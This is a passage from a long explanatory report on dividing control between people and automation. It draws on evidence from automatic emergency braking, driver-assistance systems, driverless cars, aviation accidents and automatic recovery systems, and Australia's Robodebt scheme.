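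### Half of rear-end crashes

The largest study of AEB comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), run by carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The US transport department funds PARTS, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation does the analysis. Every participant must agree to decisions on the partnership's analyses, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, so any carmaker in it could block one.

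PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) combined carmakers' records of 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. It did not know how far each car had travelled. Instead, it used the number of times another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure to traffic, since the car's own AEB should not affect that:

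effect of AEB = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the counts were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. These raw counts imply that AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 58%. After PARTS adjusted for differences in drivers, roads, weather and vehicles, the estimated reduction was 49%, with an uncertainty range of 48% to 50%. It was 46% for cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% for those from 2021–2023.

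False braking could bias this method in AEB's favour. If a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the formula treats the crash as evidence that the car spends more time in traffic. If AEB raised the number of hits from behind by 5%, the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 46%, and the estimate would also leave out the harm from the extra hits. Cicchino's study avoids this bias by measuring exposure in insured vehicle years, and it found nearly the same reduction. But it also left out crashes in which the study car was only hit from behind, so neither figure is the net effect on all crashes.

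Track tests also suggest that the braking itself prevents crashes. Models that failed NHTSA's emergency braking tests had smaller crash reductions than AEB cars overall. Careful owners alone would not explain this difference unless they also tended to choose models that passed. But models without test results had larger reductions than average, and PARTS advises caution in interpreting that group's results.

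A later report, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), separates the results by the worst injury in each crash. Uncertainty ranges are in brackets.

| System and the crashes it should prevent | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
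| Pedestrian AEB, hitting a person outside a vehicle | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane warning alone, leaving the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Lane warning with brief steering, leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |

For pedestrian AEB, the "all crashes" column covers only crashes with a reported injury.

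AEB prevented a smaller share of the worst crashes than of moderate ones. PARTS suggests this is because the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, beyond what the systems can handle. Even so, AEB achieved a large reduction of 42% in the worst crashes, so its benefit is not limited to minor collisions.

Among lane systems that warn the driver and those that also steer, only the ones that could steer the car briefly back into its lane clearly reduced crashes. But the ranges of the estimates overlap, and steering reduced total crashes by at most a few percentage points more than warning did. A system that acts directly therefore isn't always much better than one that warns. A car leaving its lane may be avoiding an obstacle, or its driver may be asleep, and nudging the wheel won't help much in either case.

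All these figures are for cars built with a system, whether or not it was switched on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had turned it off, the benefit of a working system would be larger than estimated.

AEB worked less well in the dark, on wet roads, on curves and for older drivers. It also prevented fewer crashes into motorcycles, buses and large trucks. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of the cars in rear-end crashes on wintry roads and curves, and among older drivers. On ice, a car may brake at the right moment and still hit the car ahead. The report was meant only to identify conditions that need more research, and it did not measure how many crashes AEB prevented.

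### Pedestrians after dark

Pedestrian AEB has a weaker record, and studies disagree about how much it helps. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports 27% fewer pedestrian crashes in cars that had it, three times the reduction PARTS estimated. Unlike IIHS, PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters, whom a system designed for pedestrians may not recognise. The two studies also covered different models and states and measured exposure differently, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause.

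In the IIHS study, the benefit depended on lighting. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022) reports reductions of about 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads at night. On unlit roads at night, cars with and without the system had the same risk. According to the same article, 34% of US pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019 happened on such roads, so a system can prevent many crashes and still do little where many pedestrians die.

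PARTS found no significant difference between light conditions, but it had far fewer pedestrian crashes than rear-end crashes, and its statistical test was a cautious one. Track tests support the IIHS finding. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, which analyses 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles, also says that the safety benefits do not appear at night.

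Newer cars still have trouble detecting pedestrians at night. The motoring organisation AAA (2025) drove cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at 25 mph towards a dummy that crossed in front of them. After dark, their automatic braking systems failed to detect it about 40% of the time, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025). High-visibility clothing sometimes made detection less likely. Drivers would expect such clothing to help, so they may be least prepared to brake when the system fails to detect someone wearing it.

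In the dark, automatic emergency braking (AEB) fails mostly by not braking. Requiring the driver's approval would not prevent these failures, because when the system doesn't detect a pedestrian, there is no braking to approve. Pedestrians at night still depend mainly on the driver's eyesight, headlights and speed.

### Braking for nothing

AEB causes harm mainly through false braking. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with nothing in the road, and it was still open in November 2026, according to the article *NHTSA* in Land Line, a truckers' association magazine. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other truck drivers told regulators that shadows from a bridge or guardrails on a curve had triggered the brakes. NHTSA has also investigated complaints about false braking in Tesla and Honda cars.

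Complaints show that the fault exists but not how often it happens, because many drivers never report a brief false stop and some mistake a justified stop for a fault. The formula for a human check also applies to an automated one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AEB prevents one crash per car every 200 years and that one false stop in a thousand causes an equally bad crash. The system then prevents more crashes than it causes if each car makes fewer than five false stops a year. The limit would be lower for a heavy truck on a motorway, where a false stop is more dangerous.

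Carmakers can make false stops rarer by having the system wait until a collision is more certain, but waiting leaves less time to brake. Each false stop should also do less harm as more cars have AEB, because the car behind may brake automatically too.

This trade-off is part of a dispute over the US braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024. The rule requires a collision warning, AEB and pedestrian AEB on all new light vehicles (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Almost all new light vehicles already have AEB, so the rule mainly affects how well the systems must work. They must activate at up to 90 mph and avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. A carmakers' group called the no-contact requirement unrealistic when it asked a court to overturn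 the rule (Claims Journal, 2025). The case was on hold as of April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal was open for public comment for 60 days, so the 2029 deadline still applied at the end of November, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change is final. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

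The agency says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. That is compatible with the improvement PARTS found, because most police-reported crashes are less demanding than the hardest tests. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. They are right that systems short of the full standard still prevent crashes, but carmakers sell those systems anyway, so the delay allows only the extra crashes that better systems would have prevented.

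### Drivers who supervise

Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead for long stretches, while the driver watches and takes over when needed. It uses much the same sensors and brakes as AEB, but relies on the driver to catch its mistakes.

The crash records show much less benefit from supervised driving. PARTS studied lane centring, the continuous steering on which partial automation depends. Cars with only lane warning and brief steering left the road 5.3% less often than cars with none of these features, while cars that also had lane centring left it 4.4% less often. Only the cars with lane centring had a significant reduction in fatal or serious crashes. That reduction was 12%, but the uncertainty range was 0.9% to 21.2%. The data don't show how many of these drivers were using lane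 centring when they crashed.

In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of crashes and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented more crashes than AEB and similar features already did. Nissans with the system had fewer crashes in some comparisons, but the difference was not concentrated on the roads where drivers would mostly use it, so other changes to the cars may explain the gap. Both studies covered early systems, and newer ones may do better.

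Carmakers' own figures are a poor guide to how safe their driving software is. Tesla has published figures showing that its cars drive many more miles per crash with Autopilot on than the US average. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Teslas are newer than the average car, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

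Studies of attention suggest why supervision adds so little. Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave volunteers cars with partial automation for a month. As the drivers got used to a Volvo system, they became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone while it was on. In a later IIHS study of Tesla drivers, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues found that people learned the timing of the car's reminders to pay attention, responded quickly enough to stop them from escalating, and went back to what they were doing. A driver who tugs the wheel is present but may not be watching the road.

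NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot in 2024, after a long investigation. In many of the crashes it reviewed, an attentive driver would have had several seconds to see the hazard, but the actual driver braked or steered late or not at all. Tesla had already recalled the software to add stronger reminders, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether they worked. Investigators looked at cases in which something had gone wrong, so the crashes can't be used to calculate a rate. But they do show that a driver can be legally responsible for watching and still fail to intervene in time.

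Even a driver who looks up in time has to work out what is happening before she can act, and at 110 km/h a car covers about 92 metres in three seconds. Pilots who suddenly have to take over from automation face a related problem, but they usually have more training and more time.

### Cars without a driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries passengers in driverless cars in several US cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published a peer-reviewed study comparing its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas. They calculated the human rate from police-reported crashes and traffic estimates, and adjusted it for unreported crashes.

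Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes that caused injuries, and fewer that set off an airbag. The reduction was especially large at junctions, and the cars also injured fewer pedestrians and cyclists. They had fewer crashes with serious injuries too, but that estimate was much less certain because such crashes are rare. Crashes counted regardless of who was to blame, so the company couldn't improve its record by blaming other drivers.

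The human benchmark is the weakest part of the comparison. Waymo has to report even minor contact to regulators, while many human drivers exchange phone numbers and leave. Correcting for this requires estimating how many crashes go unreported, so results for crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are more reliable than results for scrapes. Waymo's cars may also use easier or harder streets than the average driver in the same county. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without AEB, which makes it the right benchmark for predicting what would happen if driverless cars replaced a cross-section of today's traffic. But it overstates Waymo's relative safety for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a new taxi with a sober driver.

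A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared liability claims, which reflect responsibility as well as damage, for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo had far fewer claims than both the overall benchmark and a separate benchmark of newer cars with modern safety systems. Old cars are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although Waymo supplied data and staff, and the benchmark still included some drunk and distracted drivers.

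Neither study establishes the rate of fatal crashes. The engineer Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has argued for years that companies need far more miles before they can claim to save lives. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before the chance of doing so at the human rate fell to 5%. Software updates make this harder, because miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

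In 2024, Waymo recalled the software in its driverless cars after two of them hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an odd angle. Both cars had misjudged how the truck would move. Waymo issued later recalls after its cars hit gates and chains and after they passed stopped school buses. As with the offices that shared one file-clearing program, every car with the same software could repeat a mistake until an update fixed it.

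A human driver might have reduced the harm in a driverless-car crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car, driven by a person, hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It did not recognise that she was underneath and tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a collision. Most people who had just hit a pedestrian would have got out to look before moving.

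Driverless cars still get some help from people. When a Waymo car's software can't tell whether a lane is closed, for example, it can send a question to remote staff. They give information or suggest a path, but the car keeps driving itself. Remote staff can't prevent a collision that is a second away, but they can help with situations the software can't interpret reliably. Waymo's crash record includes the effect of this help, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform without it.

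Remote help can also cause delay. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do. Waymo said that its cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops, but that the surge of requests created a backlog and added to congestion. Remote confirmation works when cars need it occasionally, but it failed when hundreds needed it at once for the same reason. Staff can also give a wrong answer, so adding them does not guarantee a safer decision.

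### What makes braking an easy case

Automatic braking has the strongest record of these systems partly because its task is narrow. A collision is a clear failure, sensors can often predict it from distance and speed, and nearly everyone agrees that the car should avoid it. Bail and child-welfare decisions have none of these advantages. The braking also lasts only seconds, and a driver who knows that the car is braking by mistake can often override it.

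The driver is also still driving before and after automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts. She chooses the speed, notices the child behind a parked van and slows down for a road the sensors can't read. The AEB results therefore describe a human driver with an automated check, and they aren't evidence that a car drives safely without her. That evidence has to come from miles driven by driverless cars.

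Unlike automatic emergency braking, an agent clearing a shared drive has no reliable measure of how close it is to deleting something important, and the deletion can usually wait an hour for a person's answer. The need for speed justifies braking without the driver's consent, but it would justify an agent acting alone only where waiting would do comparable damage.

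## Aviation accidents and automatic recovery systems

After an air accident, investigators can usually work out from the flight recorders what the automation did, what the pilots said to each other and how many seconds they had to respond. Few road crashes are recorded in such detail. But like the investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, accident reports can't show how often a way of dividing control between people and automation fails.

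### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two planes died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). The units on two converging aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

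A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb. One of the crew pointed this out, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The 757's crew also descended, as their own TCAS had instructed. The Tupolev's first instruction to climb came a little over half a minute before the collision, and a more urgent one came eight seconds before impact.

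The Tupolev's crew knew that the controller's instruction conflicted with their TCAS advisory, but they didn't know that the 757 was descending. The controller didn't know what either aircraft's TCAS had advised. The 757's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not react.

If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have separated. The controller's plan might also have worked if neither aircraft had carried TCAS, because the 757 would probably have stayed level. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU concluded that the design of TCAS requires pilots to follow its instructions. But the rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory, which Aviation Safety Network lists among the causes. International rules now make clear that pilots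 should follow TCAS over a controller, and the autopilots of some newer airliners can fly the manoeuvre.

This is good evidence for limiting overrides when a machine has coordinated a plan that the person can't see. It is weaker evidence for removing controllers, who normally keep aircraft apart long before TCAS has to act. Only one controller was working that night while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years.

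### Air France 447

In July 2012, France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009*, about an Air France Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The plane went from cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the water in four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died.

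Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France 447. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the resulting disagreement between the speed readings disconnected the autopilot and switched the flight controls to a reduced mode. In this mode, the computers no longer stopped the pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings would lose lift (a stall). The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable speed readings.

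One of the pilots raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning also became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated their data as invalid, and it started again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose and the speed rose.

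A different division of control might well have saved the people on board. The usual response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a known nose angle and engine power, and neither requires an airspeed reading. A computer could have held both while the crew worked out what was wrong. Better maintenance could also have prevented the handover. Airbus and Air France knew the speed probes had a weakness and had begun replacing them two days before the crash. The European regulator had decided not to require the change.

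### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* describes a position similar to the crew's. She observed that designers often automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

As described earlier, an operator may lack practice and have difficulty watching for rare failures. If the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than she does, she may also be unable to tell whether its decisions are right. She also needs time to find out the system's state before she can act sensibly. Bainbridge pointed out that early automation benefited from operators who had learned to do the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

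Training can reduce the problem, but only for failures that someone has foreseen. AVweb reports that the Air France crew's training met regulatory standards, and Flying's *The Final Chapter* notes that the BEA still asked for significant improvements in airline training. Loss of skill is also a concern among private pilots. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a US safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes.

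Autopilots fly long stretches more steadily than tired people can, and none of this implies that airliners would be safer without them. Bainbridge mainly objects to a particular compromise, in which the machine does all the easy work and then hands control to a person all at once.

### The 737 MAX crashes

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation acted directly on the controls when it should not have. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

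MCAS responded to the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but the software used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false high reading soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots used switches on the control column to bring it back up, but after a short pause MCAS pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed within minutes, and everyone on board died.

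The Lion Air pilots had no way of knowing that MCAS was pushing the nose down, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. After that crash, Boeing told pilots to switch off the electric motor that moves the tail, and the Ethiopian crew did so. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could hardly turn the wheel that moves the tail by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

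Boeing had assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised this assumption in 2019. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced only the tail movement, without the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that a failed sensor would also trigger. In the earlier formula's terms, Boeing had put the crew's catch rate close to 1 without measuring it in realistic conditions.

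Because Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a fault quickly, it rated the fault as less dangerous, which made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. The human check provided false reassurance, and the passengers might have been safer if Boeing had assumed the pilots would do nothing. Sherry and Bashatah (2025), in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, argue that regulators need new standards for how quickly an operator can step in.

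After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off when they disagree. The new version also acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes without the pilots having to diagnose the fault.

### The last moment to pull up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or have fainted in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force and NASA. When a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up at five times the force of gravity (5g) and returns control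 to the pilot.

Older systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the weaknesses of these systems: they gave false alarms, pilots could misread a warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the ground. In simplified form, it calculates

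time left = (height above ground − height lost during recovery) ÷ rate of descent

For a steady 5g pull-up, the height lost is roughly v²(1 − cos θ) / 4g, where v is the speed, θ is the angle of the dive and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The 4 appears because gravity cancels about one of the five g. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. It would lose about 50 metres during half a second of rolling upright and another 140 during the pull-up. At 1,000 metres above flat ground, the system can therefore wait about 8 seconds before starting the recovery. Allowing two seconds for a pilot to approve the recovery would mean acting 200 metres higher, which would interrupt many more dives that the pilot already meant to pull out of.

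The real calculation is more detailed. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of a demonstration flight after tests in 1998, describes a running simulation of the F-16 that tracks its fuel, the weight and drag of its weapons, and the computer's delays. Two arrowheads typically appeared on the pilot's display five seconds before the system took over, then moved together until their points met.

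Engineers had to decide how late the automatic recovery system should act. Lyons and colleagues describe tests in which pilots dived at terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers used the results to make the system act later than a normal pilot would but early enough for the aircraft to clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system has few opportunities to interfere.

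### Who can override the recovery

The test team at first let pilots override the recovery completely, because pilots insisted on final authority. The team then found that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. In the 1998 version, the pilot therefore couldn't roll the aircraft against the system during a recovery, but he could pull up harder. He could also cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. Lockheed Martin also mentions a pilot override in its account of the system now in service.

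This arrangement makes it hard for a pilot to disrupt the recovery by accident, such as by slumping unconscious against the stick or, when disoriented, confidently pushing it in the wrong direction. A fully aware pilot can still easily stop the recovery by pressing a switch.

The designers also ranked the system's priorities as doing no harm, then not interfering with the mission, then preventing a collision. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a page from a software project of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that such a system switches itself off if it can't verify its sensor data on the aircraft's position in the air. It may then fail to prevent a crash, but it is less likely to cause one. The original MCAS, by contrast, acted on a reading it had not checked.

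In one recorded rescue, a student pilot in Arizona fainted during an 8.4g turn. His instructor saw the jet diving and called "Two, recover!" three times over the radio, with no effect. According to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), the jet's automatic collision avoidance system began its recovery at around 8,700 feet and about 650 knots. The instructor, a human monitor, had noticed the problem in time and knew what to do, but he had no way to move the student's controls.

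### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. These totals may be out of date, because the company's page still refers to 2020 as a future year. A company executive gave the same totals in December 2026, saying "at least" 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The article also reports that Israel will soon fit the system to its own F-16s. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the aircraft saved.

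Counting a save requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which is easier here than in most of the research described so far because the system acts only when almost no time is left. A fainting pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died. Some disoriented pilots might have recovered just in time, so the true number of lives saved could be slightly lower. According to the FAA project's page, no F-16 had flown into the ground in the eight years since the Air Force installed the system. This would be stronger evidence if the page also gave the hours flown and the number of such crashes before and after installation.

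In *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article by Shapiro, the physician and pilot Pete Mapes recalls that the Air Force had based its decision to halt the program on an earlier study that didn't account for flying hours. He obtained the hours, recalculated the accident rates and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or couldn't react at all.

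The system can still cause harm by changing how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust it too much may take greater risks, and that the arrowheads could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit. The number of saves doesn't reflect any crashes that this behaviour might cause.

Automatic recovery would be harder in small civilian aircraft. They can't climb as steeply as fighters, so a system may need to choose between climbing straight ahead and turning left or right. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes 53 test flights in which an experimental version avoided terrain with few unnecessary activations, but which also exposed critical software faults. LeClair et al. would require that the pilot be able to disconnect the system immediately.

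### Landing without a pilot

Emergency autoland is designed to land a small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself when it detects certain emergencies. The system then chooses an airport, broadcasts messages to controllers, lands and stops on the runway. Garmin introduced its version in 2019, and more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine.

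The system was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. At that height, people without extra oxygen can become confused and lose consciousness within minutes. The system took over and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) points out that neither pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they chose to let the system continue as a "conservative judgment", although its automated messages described them as incapacitated. A controller who believed those messages would have had no reason to expect the pilots to intervene. The pilots' decision was sensible because they had reason to doubt that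 their own judgement would last. The landing shows that the system could finish a real flight, but the pilots were monitoring it and could have taken over.

In the worst case autoland is meant to handle, the pilot is unconscious and the passenger can't fly. Without autoland, the plane would usually crash, so even a system that often failed would reduce harm. It would need a much better record to justify replacing a healthy pilot.

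### A flight that people saved

In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged fuel lines, wiring and hydraulic systems. The aircraft's computers then displayed dozens of fault messages, each with its own checklist.

The aircraft could still fly, so the crew of Qantas 32 stayed in the air for most of an hour while they worked through the messages. Some checklists called for moving fuel between tanks, but the crew could not trust the damaged fuel system and decided against it. They also tested how the aircraft handled at low speed before committing to landing. They landed in Singapore with little runway to spare, and nobody on board was hurt.

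The engineers who wrote the checklists had not planned for so many faults at once. Each checklist made sense for the fault it addressed, but the crew had to judge whether following it was still safe when other systems had failed too. Software that carried out every checklist might have pumped fuel towards a leak.

The crew also had advantages that the Air France co-pilots lacked: time, a stable aircraft, reliable speed readings and two extra captains who happened to be in the cockpit. The autopilot flew much of the time, which let the crew concentrate on the damage. Qantas 32 is therefore a strong example of people working with automation, and it gives little support to flying everything by hand.

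### Why "human error" is a misleading total

Investigators find human error in most aviation accidents, but this doesn't show that removing people would prevent most of them. Accident statistics leave out the flights on which people prevented an accident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two airlines each have 50 crashes over many years. At each airline, pilots' mistakes cause 30 of the crashes, and pilots fail to correct a dangerous technical fault in another 10. No pilot or computer could have prevented the last 10. Investigators would blame human error for 80% of the crashes at each airline.

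| Invented airline | Faults pilots corrected | Crashes with pilots | Crashes without pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rescues | 90 | 50 | 110 |
| Few rescues | 10 | 50 | 30 |

The last column shows what would happen if a computer made none of the pilots' mistakes but also corrected none of the faults. Removing the pilots would then more than double the number of crashes at the first airline and cut it by 40% at the second, even though the two airlines' accident records look the same. An airline would have to know how many faults its pilots corrected to tell which effect removing them would have.

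Those corrections are easy to miss, even when they are important. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them realise they should switch off the tail motor, and they reached their destination. Their report left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor, and the airline sent the aircraft out again the next morning. A fuller report might have prevented the crash.

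SETP's *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk for test pilots, criticizes safety reporting for concentrating on pilot error and having no formal way to record good interventions beyond free-form comments. A rating scale could at least distinguish a pilot who corrected a minor nuisance from one who prevented a crash.

Some researchers have tried to count ordinary interventions. Airlines sometimes put trained observers in the cockpit on routine flights to note problems and how the crew handles them. A US working group on flight-deck automation used such observations in a 2013 report, which found that pilots often handle equipment malfunctions on flights that end normally. In 2019, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA estimated that there were many thousands of these flights for every accident attributed to human error.

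That ratio shows how much of a pilot's work is missing from accident statistics, but not how many crashes pilots prevented or how much of their work needs a person. Most malfunctions are minor, backup equipment would have handled some of them, and a computer could have followed many of the same procedures. Pilots may also behave more carefully with an observer behind them.

Researchers could narrow the gap by replaying a random sample of these malfunctions in a simulator and letting the automation continue without the crew. The simulated flights that ended badly would give an estimate of how often crews had prevented a bad outcome. For a fair comparison, researchers would also need to replay flights on which pilots made mistakes and count how often the automation alone would have avoided them.

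## Public agencies that removed human checks, and laws that require them

In the 2010s, Australia and the US state of Michigan each used a computer program to accuse people of receiving too much in benefits, without an official reviewing the case first. Both governments later had to refund people they had wrongly pursued. A royal commission, auditors and judges have since examined the two systems and recorded who could have noticed the errors and when. Neither government kept a comparable group of cases under the old procedure, so it is harder to tell how much of the harm came from removing staff.

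### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services began the scheme commonly known as Robodebt in 2015. Its purpose was to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A recipient's benefit depended on her earnings each fortnight, but the department relied on tax records of her annual earnings. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight.

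Suppose, with invented figures and a simplified benefit, that a student earns nothing during the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and receives the full benefit. She then graduates, leaves the benefit and earns A$1,300 a fortnight for the other 13, a total of A$16,900. Averaging gives her A$650 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the scheme calculates

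claimed debt = 13 × 0.5 × (650 − 150) = A$3,250

although she owes nothing. Someone who really earned A$650 in every fortnight and hid it would owe exactly that amount, and the yearly total can't distinguish the two. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as Austaxpolicy points out.

Before the scheme moved online, compliance officers investigated mismatches between tax records and reported earnings, and could ask the person or her employer for details. From 2016, the department sent recipients to a website to explain the mismatch themselves. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be six years old, the program averaged her income and issued a debt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating or notifying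 debts during this phase. The letters did not explain the basis of the debt, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes, so people could hardly tell whether the debt was wrong.

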